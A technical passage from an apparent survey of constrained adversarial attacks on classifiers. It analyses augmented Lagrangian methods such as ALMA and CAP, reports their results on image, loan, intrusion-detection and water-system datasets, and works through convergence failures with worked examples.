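Its minimiser has an exact formula because the squared distance depends only on the sum and product of the two features. For ρ ≥ 3, the product at the minimiser is 2 + 1/ρ and the score is 3/(1 + ρ). These are 2.1 and 0.27 at ρ = 10, and 2.001 and 0.003 at ρ = 1,000. The minimiser therefore breaks the rule and keeps its original class for every finite ρ. A margin of c = −0.0001 on the score helps only once ρ reaches 30,000, and the rule needs a separate margin.

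The numerators 1 and 3 are the Lagrange multipliers of the two constraints at the true solution. Nocedal and Wright (2006), in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, derive more generally that a squared penalty leaves each constraint violated by about its multiplier divided by ρ. The penalty's slope is zero at the edge of the valid region, so it cannot balance the pull back towards the original input there. The minimiser therefore lies outside the region, where the slope is steep enough to match that pull.

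Raising ρ makes the function harder to minimise. Without the rule, the penalised function in the example has curvature 1 along the decision boundary and 1 + 2ρ across it. At ρ = 1,000, gradient descent diverges if its step size exceeds about 0.001. With steps that small, it needs thousands of iterations to move a useful distance along the boundary. Nocedal and Wright call this ill-conditioning and note that it also causes many faster solvers to fail.

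Nocedal and Wright prove that a smooth penalty on violations cannot give the exact solution, except in the unusual case where the objective's gradient is zero at that solution. Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids this problem because it penalizes the violation itself and not its square, but it is not differentiable at the constraint boundary, where the solution lies.

### How multipliers remove the shortfall

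An augmented Lagrangian adds a linear term to the squared penalty. For a constraint h = 0, the two terms are λh + ½ρh², where λ is the current estimate of the multiplier. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) traces the function to work by Hestenes and Powell in 1969 and Rockafellar in 1973.

At a minimiser of the new function, the gradient of the constraint has weight λ + ρh. In the KKT equation, the same gradient has the true multiplier λ* as its weight. Setting the two equal gives

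h ≈ (λ* − λ)/ρ, and hence the update λ_new = λ + ρh.

The violation now depends on the error in λ, so a better estimate reduces it without any increase in ρ. The classical method alternates between minimising over δ and updating the multipliers. On the example, with ρ fixed at 10 and both multipliers starting at zero, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | λ for the rule | μ for the class | Product | Score |
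|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.727 | 2 | 0.0248 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.975 | 2 | 0.00225 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.998 | 2 | 0.000205 |

The error in μ shrinks by a factor of 11 in each round. A squared penalty alone would need ρ = 14,640 to reach the fourth round's score. With c = −0.0001, the fifth round crosses the decision boundary. λ is correct after a single round only because the squared distance in this example is linear in the product.

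Multipliers also remove a weakness of C-PGD, whose result changed when x₁x₂ ≤ 2 was rewritten as the equivalent constraint 0.1x₁x₂ ≤ 0.2. The multiplier for the rewritten constraint would settle at 10 instead of 1, without changing the solution. The way a constraint is written still affects how fast the method converges.

### ALMA

In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) found that the classical augmented Lagrangian method was too slow to compete with attacks that use a few hundred gradients, because it must finish a minimisation before each multiplier update. Their attack, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the multiplier together at every iteration. It has one multiplier, for the misclassification constraint, and keeps pixels between 0 and 1 by clipping.

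ALMA does not use the plain difference between logits as its constraint, since that changes when someone rescales the network's outputs. It uses

m = (Z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit),

which is positive while the classifier is right and never exceeds 1. The denominator needs at least three classes, so a two-class model for loans or network traffic would need a different constraint.

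One iteration works as follows:

1. Compute m at the current point.
2. Compute the slope of the penalty function at m, and move the multiplier μ part of the way towards it.
3. Take a gradient step that reduces the distance plus the penalty, and clip the pixels.
4. Every ten iterations, multiply ρ by 1.2 if the attack has not yet fooled the classifier and m has fallen by less than 5 percent.

At the end, ALMA returns the shortest adversarial perturbation it has visited.

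The penalty function is μm + μρm² + ρ²m³/6 when m is positive and μm/(1 − ρm) when m is negative. Its slope at m = 0 is μ, so a multiplier that is already correct does not change at the boundary. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 3.5 at m = 1 and 0.25 at m = −1. The usual quadratic penalty, PHR (Powell–Hestenes–Rockafellar), has slopes of 2 and 0 at the same points.

Rony and colleagues cite a numerical comparison in which a PHR method was the more robust of the two, but they found that the steeper function worked better for attacks. With PHR, the multiplier grew so slowly that ALMA had still not fooled the classifier when it next checked the penalty parameter ρ, so it raised ρ. A larger ρ makes success more likely but gives a final perturbation with a larger norm.

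Updating the multiplier at every iteration makes it spike, and during a spike the penalty dominates and the perturbation grows. ALMA therefore smooths the updates, giving the old multiplier 90 percent of the weight in its 1,000-iteration version. On one handwritten digit, this smoothing reduced the final norm from 2.13 to 1.71. The step size stays constant until the attack first succeeds, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value while the attack shortens the perturbation.

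The table gives l2 results for attacks with 1,000 iterations, except Carlini and Wagner's, which had up to 90,000. APGD, the adaptive version of projected gradient descent, solves the problem for a fixed perturbation budget ε, so Rony and colleagues ran it inside a binary search over ε. Every figure is a geometric mean over three or four networks.

| Attack | MNIST success (%) | MNIST median | CIFAR-10 median | ImageNet median |
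|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 40.20 | – | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DDN | 99.83 | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| FAB | 96.28 | 1.77 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| FMN | 96.02 | 1.77 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| APGD with search | 99.98 | 2.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| ALMA | 100 | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

ALMA matched or came close to the best attack on each dataset, using at most a fifth as many gradient computations as APGD with search. Its advantage is more its consistency across datasets than smaller perturbations. It also needs its full number of iterations to perform well. With only 100 iterations, its median perturbation norm on MNIST rose to 2.38, while DDN's rose only to 1.86.

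On the provably robust MNIST network, DDN's median perturbation norm after 1,000 iterations was 0.97, smaller than ALMA's 1.26, although DDN found no adversarial example for 0.7 percent of the images. The SuperDeepFool comparison lists DDN's success rate for 1,000 iterations beside a median of 1.46, which is Rony and colleagues' figure for 100 iterations.

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues measured an l2 optimality of 98.9 percent for ALMA on one network. A version of APGD that targets specific classes reached the same figure with about half as many passes.

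### From inequalities to one smooth function

An attack that includes rules between features needs a multiplier for each rule. Constrained Adversarial Perturbation (CAP), a method by Nishad and colleagues, starts from the minimum-norm problem with the margin c.

The update λ + ρh was for equalities, so CAP first turns each inequality into one. It adds a slack variable φ_j ≥ 0 that takes up the unused room in rule j, and another, θ ≥ 0, for the misclassification constraint:

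g_j(x+δ) + φ_j − b_j = 0 and y·f(x+δ) + θ − c = 0.

In the augmented Lagrangian, rule j then contributes

λ_j(g_j + φ_j − b_j) + ½ρ_j(g_j + φ_j − b_j)².

For a fixed δ this is an upward parabola in φ_j. Setting its derivative to zero gives φ_j = b_j − g_j − λ_j/ρ_j. If that number is negative, the best permitted value is zero, so

φ_j = max{0, b_j − g_j − λ_j/ρ_j}.

Adding g_j − b_j to both sides removes the slack variable from the problem:

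ζ_j = g_j + φ_j − b_j = max{g_j − b_j, −λ_j/ρ_j}.

The same steps for the misclassification constraint, with multiplier μ and penalty parameter ρ₀, give ξ = max{y·f − c, −μ/ρ₀}. What remains is a function of the perturbation and the multipliers,

L = ½‖δ‖² + Σ (λ_jζ_j + ½ρ_jζ_j²) + μξ + ½ρ₀ξ²,

and CAP looks for the δ that minimises L while the multipliers maximise it. Completing the square shows that each constraint's share of L is the PHR function, the one that Rony and colleagues passed over for ALMA.

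The gradient of L with respect to δ shows how a rule acts on the search. It is

δ + Σ max{0, λ_j + ρ_j(g_j − b_j)}·∇g_j + max{0, μ + ρ₀(y·f − c)}·y∇f.

A constraint satisfied by a margin greater than λ_j/ρ_j has weight zero and does not affect the step. Otherwise, its weight grows in proportion to the violation. When the constraints hold and the weights have stopped changing, setting the gradient of the augmented Lagrangian to zero gives the KKT stationarity condition.

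### The algorithm for one input

CAP starts with δ = 0, multipliers drawn at random between 0 and 0.0001, and every penalty parameter at 1. Each iteration then has three steps:

1. Move δ against the gradient of L, with step size α.
2. Raise each multiplier along its own gradient, with the penalty parameter as step size. For rule j this gives λ_j ← λ_j + ρ_jζ_j, which equals max{0, λ_j + ρ_j(g_j − b_j)}.
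3. Every r iterations, multiply the penalty parameters by a factor τ > 1, up to a cap of, for example, 10,000.

No multiplier can become negative, so the KKT sign conditions always hold. Each constraint has its own penalty parameter, so a user can also treat some constraints as stricter than others. Like ALMA, CAP updates the multipliers without first completing a minimisation. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that every fixed point of this kind of scheme is a KKT point, and that the scheme converges from nearby starting points under regularity conditions, with a large enough penalty and small enough steps.

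The third step of the published listing for one input mistakenly sets the penalty parameter to the maximum of the cap and τρ_j, where the listing for many inputs uses the minimum. With a cap of 10,000, the first update would take the parameter from 1 to 10,000, and later updates would raise it without limit. The single-input listing also raises the penalty on every constraint, while the listing for many inputs raises it only on constraints that the current point violates.

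The listing as printed would probably fail with plain gradient steps. In the two-feature example without its rule, steps of 0.01 become unstable near the solution once ρ exceeds about 66, and even the correct cap on ρ, 10,000, is far above that.

The settings Nishad and colleagues report avoid much of this trouble. On three of their five datasets, they kept every penalty parameter at 1, so neither the cap nor the growth factor had any effect. On the other two, they used Adam, which limits the size of each step, with α = 0.01.

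### What a run looks like

The two-feature example shows how CAP behaves without its rule when α = 0.01 and the penalty parameter is fixed at 1, as on those three datasets. The smallest perturbation has length 1.41, and the correct multiplier is 1. Starting from zero, the multiplier grows while the classifier is still correct and reaches 12.7 at iteration 11. The perturbation crosses the decision boundary one iteration later, at length 1.53.

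By then the multiplier is far too large, so it keeps pushing the perturbation δ outwards, to a length of 2.42 at iteration 22. The multiplier falls to zero two iterations later. After that, only the norm term acts on δ, shortening it by 1 percent per iteration. At iteration 75, δ still fools the classifier and has length 1.43. It crosses back over the boundary at the next iteration, and its length then stays within 0.1 of the correct value.

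The attack therefore passes close to the smallest perturbation, but its output rule may not return it. CAP returns the δ with the highest success rate over all iterations. With a single input, that rate is 0 or 1, so every perturbation from iteration 12 to iteration 75 ties, including the one of length 2.42. An implementation that keeps the first of equal candidates would return one of length 1.53, which is 8 percent too long. ALMA's rule would return one of length 1.43 or less, and CAP could adopt it by comparing the norms of the successful iterates.

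If the rule x₁·x₂ ≤ 2 were restored, CAP, like DDN and FMN, would never leave the diagonal when started from (1, 1), because it has no random start.

### One perturbation for many inputs

Nishad and colleagues designed CAP mainly for universal perturbations, where a single δ must work for many inputs of one class. The method is the same except that L sums the constraint terms over all the inputs, with a separate multiplier for each input-constraint pair. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) likewise uses one multiplier per training example to fine-tune language models.

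Nishad and colleagues used CAP to learn δ from 400 inputs, limiting the l2 norm of δ to 0.4, and then added δ to 3,000 unseen inputs. The two baselines were UAP, which builds a universal perturbation from repeated DeepFool steps without enforcing the constraints, and ConAML, which handles linear constraints. Because the inputs were normal records, a successful perturbation of the traffic or water data caused a false alarm rather than hiding an attack.

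| Dataset | CAP success (%) | ConAML success (%) | UAP success (%) | CAP time (s) | ConAML time (s) | UAP time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 843.3 | 882.7 |
| IDS, network traffic | 58.3 | 10.3 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 414.5 | 388.2 |
| IoMT, medical devices | 75.4 | 35.1 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 416.4 | 337.0 |
| SWaT, water treatment | 49.6 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 458.1 | 283.6 |
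| WADI, water distribution | 12.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 415.1 | 395.0 |

CAP was at least 45 times faster because it can process all 400 inputs at once on a graphics processor, whereas the baselines process them one at a time. CAP did not do less work, since it computed 240,000 gradients (600 iterations for each of the 400 inputs) and the baselines' nested loops allow at most that many inner steps.

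### The single-input experiment

For single inputs, Nishad and colleagues compared CAP with the evolutionary attack MoEvA2 and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which ignores the rules. The l2 budget was again 0.4, between 8 and 18 percent of an average record's norm. All three attacks first ran for 300 iterations, with MoEvA2 using a population of 64 and 32 new candidates per generation. CAP and MoEvA2 then ran for 625 iterations, with MoEvA2 using a population of 640 and 320 new candidates per generation. The table shows the percentage of inputs for which each attack found a valid adversarial example.

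| Dataset | CAP, 300 | MoEvA2, 300 | PGD, 300 | CAP, 625 | MoEvA2, 625, larger population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 45.2 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 56.6 | 69.4 |
| IDS | 83.8 | 63.4 | 2.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| IoMT | 97.8 | 95.2 | 12.6 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| SWaT | 91.2 | 89.0 | 32.8 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| WADI | 25.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 28.8 | 28.0 |

The average times per iteration, in milliseconds on an ordinary processor, were:

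| Dataset | CAP, 300 | MoEvA2, 300 | PGD, 300 | CAP, 625 | MoEvA2, 625, larger population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 322.7 | 367.7 | 177.5 | 325.6 | 2,030.0 |
| IDS | 7.0 | 120.2 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 554.2 |
| IoMT | 7.0 | 124.5 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 589.3 |
| SWaT | 6.1 | 117.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 571.5 |
| WADI | 5.7 | 118.2 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 573.5 |

CAP clearly won the short runs on the loan, IDS and WADI datasets. All the rates are multiples of 0.2, so each dataset probably had about 500 inputs. In that case, the 2.2-point lead on SWaT is little more than one standard error. In the longer runs, the two attacks are indistinguishable on every dataset except the loan dataset, where MoEvA2 leads by 12.8 points, or about four standard errors.

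CAP's speed advantage is much firmer on four of the datasets. A long run on an IDS record took CAP about 5 seconds and MoEvA2 almost 6 minutes. On the loans, 300 iterations took 97 seconds with CAP and 110 with MoEvA2. Much of that time went into the classifier, a convolutional network used only for the loans, since PGD alone took 177.5 milliseconds per iteration on that dataset.

It remains open which attack would do better on the loans if both ran for the same time. MoEvA2's longer run took about 21 minutes per loan, and CAP's took about 3.4 minutes. CAP gained 11.4 points from roughly doubling its iterations, so it might have gained more if it had run for six times as long.

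MoEvA2 may also have been poorly configured. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues reported a 97.48 percent success rate for it on the loan data within an l2 budget of 0.2. The networks differ, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a rate of 19.4 percent here, with twice that budget, suggests that the 300-iteration search was too small.

CAP's success rate fell on IoMT and SWaT when its iterations rose from 300 to 625. This should not happen on the same inputs, because CAP keeps its best result and a longer run includes the shorter one. The drops are small enough that a different sample of inputs could explain them. If the inputs were the same, either the code differs from the published algorithm or the random initial multipliers matter more than their size suggests.

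The comparison leaves out CAPGD, the strongest earlier gradient attack under feature constraints. Simonetto and colleagues published CAPGD and its combination with MoEvA2 in June 2024, more than a year before CAP. Nishad and colleagues also did not run CAP with its multipliers switched off, so it is unknown how much of its success comes from the augmented Lagrangian and how much from the squared penalty and Adam.

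### No distances

CAP minimises the norm of the perturbation, but its tables don't include the norms it achieved. The success rates would be the same if every successful perturbation had a length of exactly 0.4, the budget. This is a real possibility, because Nishad and colleagues suggest shrinking any longer perturbation to the budget before evaluating it. Shrinking can also break a nonlinear constraint such as the instalment formula.

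The experiments use DeepFool only within the universal baseline, where it searches for a perturbation shared by hundreds of inputs. They therefore do not show whether CAP's perturbations for single inputs are shorter than DeepFool's, even where the rules are inactive. Rony and colleagues measured this kind of difference for image attacks by reporting medians.

CAP already computes most of what a better test would need, including the final multipliers, which can be used directly in the KKT test. That test, combined with the median norm of the valid results, would distinguish inputs where CAP converged from those where it only crossed the boundary.

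### Constraints learned from the data

The rules in these experiments are also weaker than the general formulation suggests. Nishad and colleagues had no list of rules for the two water systems, SWaT and WADI, so they learned a linear constraint from normal records. If the features obey an exact linear relation, there is a vector v with v·x = 0 for every normal record x. Such vectors form the null space of the table of normal records. For example, three meters with x₃ = x₁ + x₂ give v = (1, 1, −1).

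They take one vector from the null space, such as the sum of its basis vectors, and require

v·(x+δ) ≤ mean + standard deviation,

with both statistics computed from v·x over the normal training records. The vector does separate the classes on the water data. On unseen SWaT records, the average of v·x was 0.0098 for normal records and 0.1687 for anomalous ones, and on WADI it was 0.0097 and 0.2327. On the loans it was 0.0033 for both classes, and the attack there used only known rules. IoMT combined known rules with a learned constraint.

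The learned constraint sets an upper limit on v·x but no lower limit, so it enforces only half of the relation. Suppose the classifier in the meter example uses only x₃, which must rise by 1 to change the classification. The perturbation (0, 0, 1) lowers v·x by 1, so the constraint allows it, although the resulting reading is impossible because x₃ no longer equals x₁ + x₂. The shortest perturbation that preserves this equality is (½, ½, 1), with length 1.22. The one-sided constraint therefore understates the distance by 18 percent. Adding a matching lower limit would prevent this error.

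Adding the basis vectors loosens the constraint further. If the null space has ten dimensions, the data satisfy ten independent relations, but the sum imposes only one, and violations of opposite sign cancel. The result also depends on which basis the software returns. However, a limit one standard deviation above the mean is too strict for some genuine records. If v·x followed a normal distribution, the limit would exclude about 16 percent of genuine records, and an attack on one of those has to bring the input within the limit as well as change its class.

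On SWaT and WADI, the attacker faces one linear inequality, which explains how PGD could ignore it and still find valid adversarial examples for 32.8 percent of the SWaT records. A boundary-stepping method could also handle the inequality exactly, because the closest point on a plane that satisfies one linear inequality has a closed form. The loan dataset is a much better test of nonlinear constraints, since most of the known relations between its features are nonlinear. It is also the only dataset where MoEvA2's longer search clearly beat CAP.

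## Why the methods can fail to converge under general constraints

MoEvA2 succeeded on more of the loans than CAP's longer run did, so CAP evidently missed some valid adversarial examples. Optimisation theory shows which failures a careful augmented Lagrangian method can rule out, but CAP departs from the theory's assumptions in several ways.

### What the theorems guarantee

Bertsekas analysed the classical method, assuming an exact minimisation before each multiplier update. In 2007 Andreani, Birgin and colleagues, in *On Augmented Lagrangian Methods with General Lower-Level Constraints*, extended the theory to approximate ones. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

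1. Minimise the augmented Lagrangian over δ until its gradient is shorter than a tolerance, which shrinks to zero from round to round.
2. Update the multipliers with the usual formula, then clip them to fixed limits.
3. Keep the penalty parameter ρ if the largest violation has fallen by a set factor. Otherwise multiply ρ by a constant, with no upper limit.

If ρ stops growing, every limit point of the search satisfies all the constraints. If ρ grows without bound, a limit point may violate some of them, in which case it is a stationary point of the sum of squared violations. A limit point that satisfies all the constraints is a KKT point if it also meets a constraint qualification, which is a condition on the gradients of the active constraints. Nocedal and Wright prove a similar result for the plain squared penalty.

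A small example shows why the qualification matters. Let the score be f = 4 − x₁ − x₂, the constraint x₁² + x₂² ≤ 8 and the input (1, 0). The disc of valid inputs touches the decision boundary only at (2, 2), so the smallest valid perturbation is δ = (1, 2). Both constraint gradients at (2, 2) lie along the diagonal, and δ does not, so no combination of them cancels δ. The KKT equation therefore has no solution at (2, 2), even though that point is optimal, and the KKT test leaves a residual of length 0.71. A method that approaches (2, 2) needs ever larger multipliers. With any margin c below zero, the problem has no solution.

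Many problems fail the simplest qualification, linear independence of the gradients of the active constraints, even though the KKT conditions still hold at their local minima (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods*). The Mangasarian–Fromovitz qualification is weaker and, for inequalities, requires one direction that leads strictly inside all the active constraints. Andreani and colleagues use a still weaker qualification, constant positive linear dependence. If some combination of active gradients cancels, with non-negative weights on the inequalities, those gradients must stay linearly dependent at every nearby point. Linear constraints always satisfy this condition. The disc satisfies none of the three qualifications at (2, 2).

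A KKT point may still be a poor local minimum. If every round finds the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, a stronger result stated by Andreani and colleagues guarantees that every limit point is a global solution, as long as one exists. Birgin, Floudas and Martínez built such a method around a global solver in *Global minimization using an Augmented Lagrangian method with variable lower-level constraints* (2007). Global minimisation is practical only for small problems, so attacks on large networks must rely on the weaker theorems.

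### How CAP departs from the theory

| | Andreani and colleagues | CAP |
|---|---|---|
| Work between multiplier updates | Minimisation to a shrinking tolerance | One gradient step |
| Multipliers | Clipped to fixed limits | No upper limit |
| Penalty parameter | Times 10 unless the violation halves, no cap | Fixed at 1 on three datasets, otherwise capped |
| Functions | Continuous first derivatives | Networks with rectified linear units |

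Capping ρ does not make the theorem for bounded penalties apply to CAP. In the theorem, ρ stops growing because the violation keeps shrinking, but a cap stops ρ whether or not the violation shrinks. We therefore can't infer from the cap where the search ends.

Global convergence also typically fails unless something restrains the multipliers, according to *Elastically safeguarded augmented Lagrangian methods* (Birgin, De Marchi and Mehlitz, 2026). Fixed limits are hard to set because nobody knows the correct multipliers in advance. If the limits are too tight, the method behaves like a plain squared penalty with a very large ρ. The paper therefore lets the limits grow, but more slowly than ρ. When ρ rises tenfold, the limits rise by a factor between 1 and about 3.16, so the multipliers divided by ρ still tend to zero. Other methods, described in *Convergence analysis of primal-dual augmented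 Lagrangian methods and duality theory* (2024), raise ρ enough to compensate for any growth in the multipliers. CAP, by contrast, caps ρ and leaves the multipliers unlimited.

According to Birgin and colleagues, earlier work allows a fixed ρ if the multipliers are not clipped and a weak regularity condition holds. With clipped multipliers, however, *Augmented Lagrangian methods for fully convex composite optimization* (2025) notes that a fixed ρ does not generally give convergence, even for convex problems.

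Taking only one gradient step per multiplier update also slows convergence. In the earlier run without the rule, each iteration near the solution shrinks the oscillation by only about 1.5 percent. Reducing it to a tenth therefore takes about 150 iterations, half of CAP's shorter run, for a single linear constraint. Hounie and colleagues instead take a few gradient steps per multiplier update. They cite a proof that such a scheme converges if the error of the inner minimisation shrinks fast enough, and add that nobody knows beforehand how large ρ must be.

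### Trapped on the diagonal

With the rule x₁·x₂ ≤ 2 restored, CAP starts at the input (1, 1) and never leaves the diagonal x₁ = x₂, because the gradients of the distance, the rule and the score all lie along the diagonal there. CAP's random initial multipliers change only the lengths of these gradients, so they can't move it off the diagonal. No point on the diagonal is a valid adversarial example, since the rule requires x₁ ≤ 1.41 there and misclassification requires x₁ ≥ 2.

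If the penalty parameters are equal and large, the distance hardly matters and the search minimises the squared violation. At x₁ = x₂ = t, half of that is

½(t² − 2)² + ½(4 − 2t)².

Its derivative is 2t³ − 8, which is zero at t = ∛4 ≈ 1.587. At that point the product exceeds its limit by 0.52 and the score is 0.83, so each round adds 0.52ρ to the product rule's multiplier and 0.83ρ to the score's multiplier. Both multipliers grow without bound. This is consistent with the theorem, because (∛4, ∛4) is an infeasible stationary point.

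The search ends at the same point when ρ is fixed at 1. Full minimisations along the diagonal give t = 1.516, 1.577 and 1.585 in the first three rounds, because the multipliers add up the violations from all earlier rounds. Unequal penalties change the end point, and t settles at 1.44 if both penalty parameters are large and the rule's is ten times the other.

The trap is unstable along the direction (1, −1). The curvature of the augmented Lagrangian in that direction is 1 − w, where w = max{0, λ + ρ(x₁x₂ − 2)} is the rule's effective multiplier. A small difference between the two features therefore shrinks while w is below 1 and grows once w exceeds 1. With ρ = 10, w is already 4.95 at the first round's diagonal point, so a slightly asymmetric start leads away from the diagonal and towards one of the two true solutions.

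A smaller ρ delays the escape. With ρ = 1, w is 0.30, 0.78 and 1.30 in the first three rounds, so precise minimisations almost erase the initial difference before it can grow. Adding fresh noise after each multiplier update avoids this, but it slightly disturbs searches that were going well.

CAP's single steps preserve more of the difference. With a step size of 0.01 and ρ = 1, w passes 1 at the ninth iteration, and a difference of 0.001 grows roughly a hundredfold by about iteration 45. By then both multipliers are more than ten times too large. They can decrease only while their constraints are strictly satisfied, so the search must overshoot before it can converge.

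### The same symptoms with no solution

If the rule is instead x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3, no valid adversarial example exists, because misclassification requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4. The search settles at (1.75, 1.75), where each constraint is violated by 0.5, and both multipliers grow by ρ/2 per round. The perturbation, violations and multipliers follow the same pattern as on the diagonal, so a user cannot tell from them whether the search has failed or the input is robust. Multipliers can also grow while the search approaches the right answer, as they do on the disc.

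For convex constraints, the multipliers can settle the question. In the new example they grow at equal rates, which suggests adding the two constraint functions with equal weights:

(x₁ + x₂ − 3) + (4 − x₁ − x₂) = 1.

A valid adversarial example would make both terms zero or negative, but their sum is always 1, so none exists. The same argument works for any convex constraints when a non-negative weighted sum of the constraint functions has zero gradient and a positive value at the limit. That value is the sum's minimum, so no point can satisfy every constraint.

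The product rule is not convex, so the same calculation proves nothing here. With weights 0.52 and 0.83, the sum has a saddle point at (∛4, ∛4), where its gradient is zero but its value is about 0.95. At the true solutions, the sum is zero. The same problem arises with a neural network's score.

Hounie and colleagues handle constraints that may be too strict by relaxing them and penalizing the relaxation. In the example, if only the rule can be relaxed, its limit must rise from 3 to 4. The result is useful for diagnosis, but it isn't a valid adversarial example under the original rule.

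Some traps are true local minima with no unstable direction, so a little noise does not free the search. In the earlier example of a loan decision that flips at 45 months, the conditions are (T − 3)(T − 5) = 0 and T ≥ 3.75, with T in years. When the two conditions are weighted equally, the squared violation has such a minimum at 3.19 years. A search that minimises this violation reaches the valid answer of 5 years only if it starts above 4 years.

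### Stopping where the violation could still fall

Some interior-point methods can converge to an infeasible point that is not stationary for the constraint violation, even though a small step from there could still reduce the violation. *Failure of global convergence for a class of interior point methods* (Wächter and Biegler, 2000) gives a well-posed problem on which this happens.

The simplest form of the problem has one unknown, x, and two conditions, x² ≥ 1 and x ≥ 1. In an attack, the first could be a feature constraint and the second the misclassification condition. The original problem minimises x rather than its norm, but the answer is x = 1 either way. An interior-point method gives each inequality a slack variable, which must stay positive throughout and should equal x² − 1 or x − 1 at the end.

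From x = −2, a full step of length d makes the linearised slacks 3 − 4d and d − 3. The second is positive only if d exceeds 3, and the first is then below −9, so no full step keeps both positive and the method shortens the step. The slacks then approach zero, which leaves room for only tiny steps. Benson, Shanno and Vanderbei (2000), in *Interior-Point Methods for Nonconvex Nonlinear Programming*, ran an earlier version of their solver LOQO from this start. It jammed at x = −1.127 after ten iterations, with both slacks below a billionth.

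Moving right from there would reduce the violation. The squared violation falls all the way from x = −2 to x = 1, so a penalty method can reach the answer without getting stuck. But the sum of absolute violations has a local minimum at x = −1, so whether a point counts as an infeasible stationary point depends on how the solver measures violation. Andreani and colleagues tried a variant with x ≥ 0.5 as the second condition. Their augmented Lagrangian solver, Algencan, reached x = 1 in five rounds, while the interior-point solver Ipopt stopped and reported a stationary point of the violation.

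Benson and colleagues fixed the jamming by raising slacks that are both very small and about to change by a large factor. LOQO then solved the problem in 21 iterations. This fix takes little computation but depends on hand-set thresholds. They also describe a trust region and a modified barrier. The trust region limits each slack's change relative to its size, but it can leave a step's subproblem with no solution. The modified barrier lets slacks become slightly negative temporarily.

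### Equalities, ratios and kinks

Writing the instalment formula, an equality h = 0, as the two inequalities h ≤ 0 and −h ≤ 0 gives constraints with opposite gradients at every valid point, so linear independence and the Mangasarian–Fromovitz qualification fail at all of them. Constant positive linear dependence still holds, because the two gradients are also linearly dependent at nearby points. Andreani and colleagues tested such a pair, which confines the solution to a circle, and Algencan found the global solution from all 100 random starts.

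Writing the equality as a pair of inequalities also causes smaller, practical problems. When both multipliers are positive, the pair has twice the curvature of a single equality, which can halve the largest stable step. CAP's success test requires both inequalities to hold exactly, but a computed instalment rarely matches the formula to the last digit. A better approach is to keep one equality, with a multiplier of either sign, and accept errors below half a cent. This requires a separate update formula and a tolerance that reflects the lender's own check.

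Nishad and colleagues list ratio rules such as x_i/x_j ≤ x_k among those their formulation allows. Suppose that debt divided by income may not exceed 0.4, with both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At a debt of 0.02 and an income of 0.01, the ratio is 2 and its gradient is (100, −200). With ρ = 1 and no multiplier, one plain gradient step of size 0.01 on the penalty lowers the debt by 1.6 and raises the income by 3.2. If a step instead makes the income slightly negative and leaves the debt positive, the ratio becomes negative, so the impossible record satisfies the rule.

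Multiplying by income gives debt − 0.4·income ≤ 0, which is linear and equivalent as long as income is positive. The attack must enforce a positive lower bound on income separately. The violation of the rewritten constraint is also much smaller, 0.016 instead of 1.6, so the constraint may need a larger penalty parameter.

Nishad and colleagues also mention the maximum of two features, although their definition requires differentiable constraints and the maximum has a kink where the two features are equal. The constraint max(x₁, x₂) ≤ b is easy to handle because it is equivalent to x₁ ≤ b and x₂ ≤ b. The reverse constraint, max(x₁, x₂) ≥ b, requires at least one feature to reach b, so the user has to try each alternative or use a solver that supports binary variables.

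Rectified linear units can make the gradient zero. Let f(x) = 1 − max(0, x − 1), with the input at x = 0. The boundary is at x = 2, but the gradient is zero for all x < 1. An augmented Lagrangian attack that starts from δ = 0 never moves, even though it raises the multiplier for misclassification by ρ at every update. A random start helps only if it lands beyond x = 1.

Replacing max(0, t) with the smooth function log(1 + e^(kt))/k gives a nonzero slope where max(0, t) is flat. The two functions differ by at most 0.69/k, so a large k keeps the network nearly unchanged, but it also makes the slope tiny when t is well below zero. At k = 10, the slope at the input above is 0.00005. The attacker must still check the final perturbation on the original network.

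### Scaling and rounding

Multiplying a constraint by a constant doesn't change which inputs are valid, but it can affect whether a method converges. For example, with one feature, f = 16 − x⁴ and an input of 0.5, the boundary is at x = 2 and the correct multiplier is 1.5/32, or about 0.047. With this multiplier, the solution is a local minimum of the augmented Lagrangian only if ρ exceeds 0.0012, so ρ = 1 is more than enough.

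Dividing f by 1,000 raises that threshold a millionfold, to about 1,220. With ρ fixed at 1, the search cannot stay at x = 2 even with the exact multiplier. If the multiplier starts at zero and each minimisation is run to completion, the search stays below x = 0.75 for more than 9,000 updates, then jumps to about 19.6, a perturbation nearly 13 times as long as necessary. Dividing f by 10,000 instead raises the threshold to about 122,000, above CAP's suggested cap of 10,000.

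One remedy is to divide each constraint by the length of its gradient at the original input, which requires computing only one gradient per constraint. This fails when that gradient is zero or atypical, as with the saturated score above. The constraints can be rescaled again during the run, but each multiplier must then change in inverse proportion to its constraint's scale.

Rounding can invalidate a perturbation that the search found correctly. Suppose both features in the two-feature example must be whole numbers. Rounding the solution (3.41, 0.59) gives (3, 1), which breaks the rule because its product is 3. Of the four whole-number points around the solution, only (4, 0) is a valid adversarial example. Its distance from the input is 3.16, compared with 2.45 for the continuous solution.

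Trying every combination of rounding up and down finds (4, 0), but 20 whole-number features give about a million combinations. Fixing a few rounded features at a time and re-optimising the others takes less computation, but an early choice may rule out the best answer. Mixed-integer solvers handle whole numbers exactly, but only for small networks.

### After a failed run

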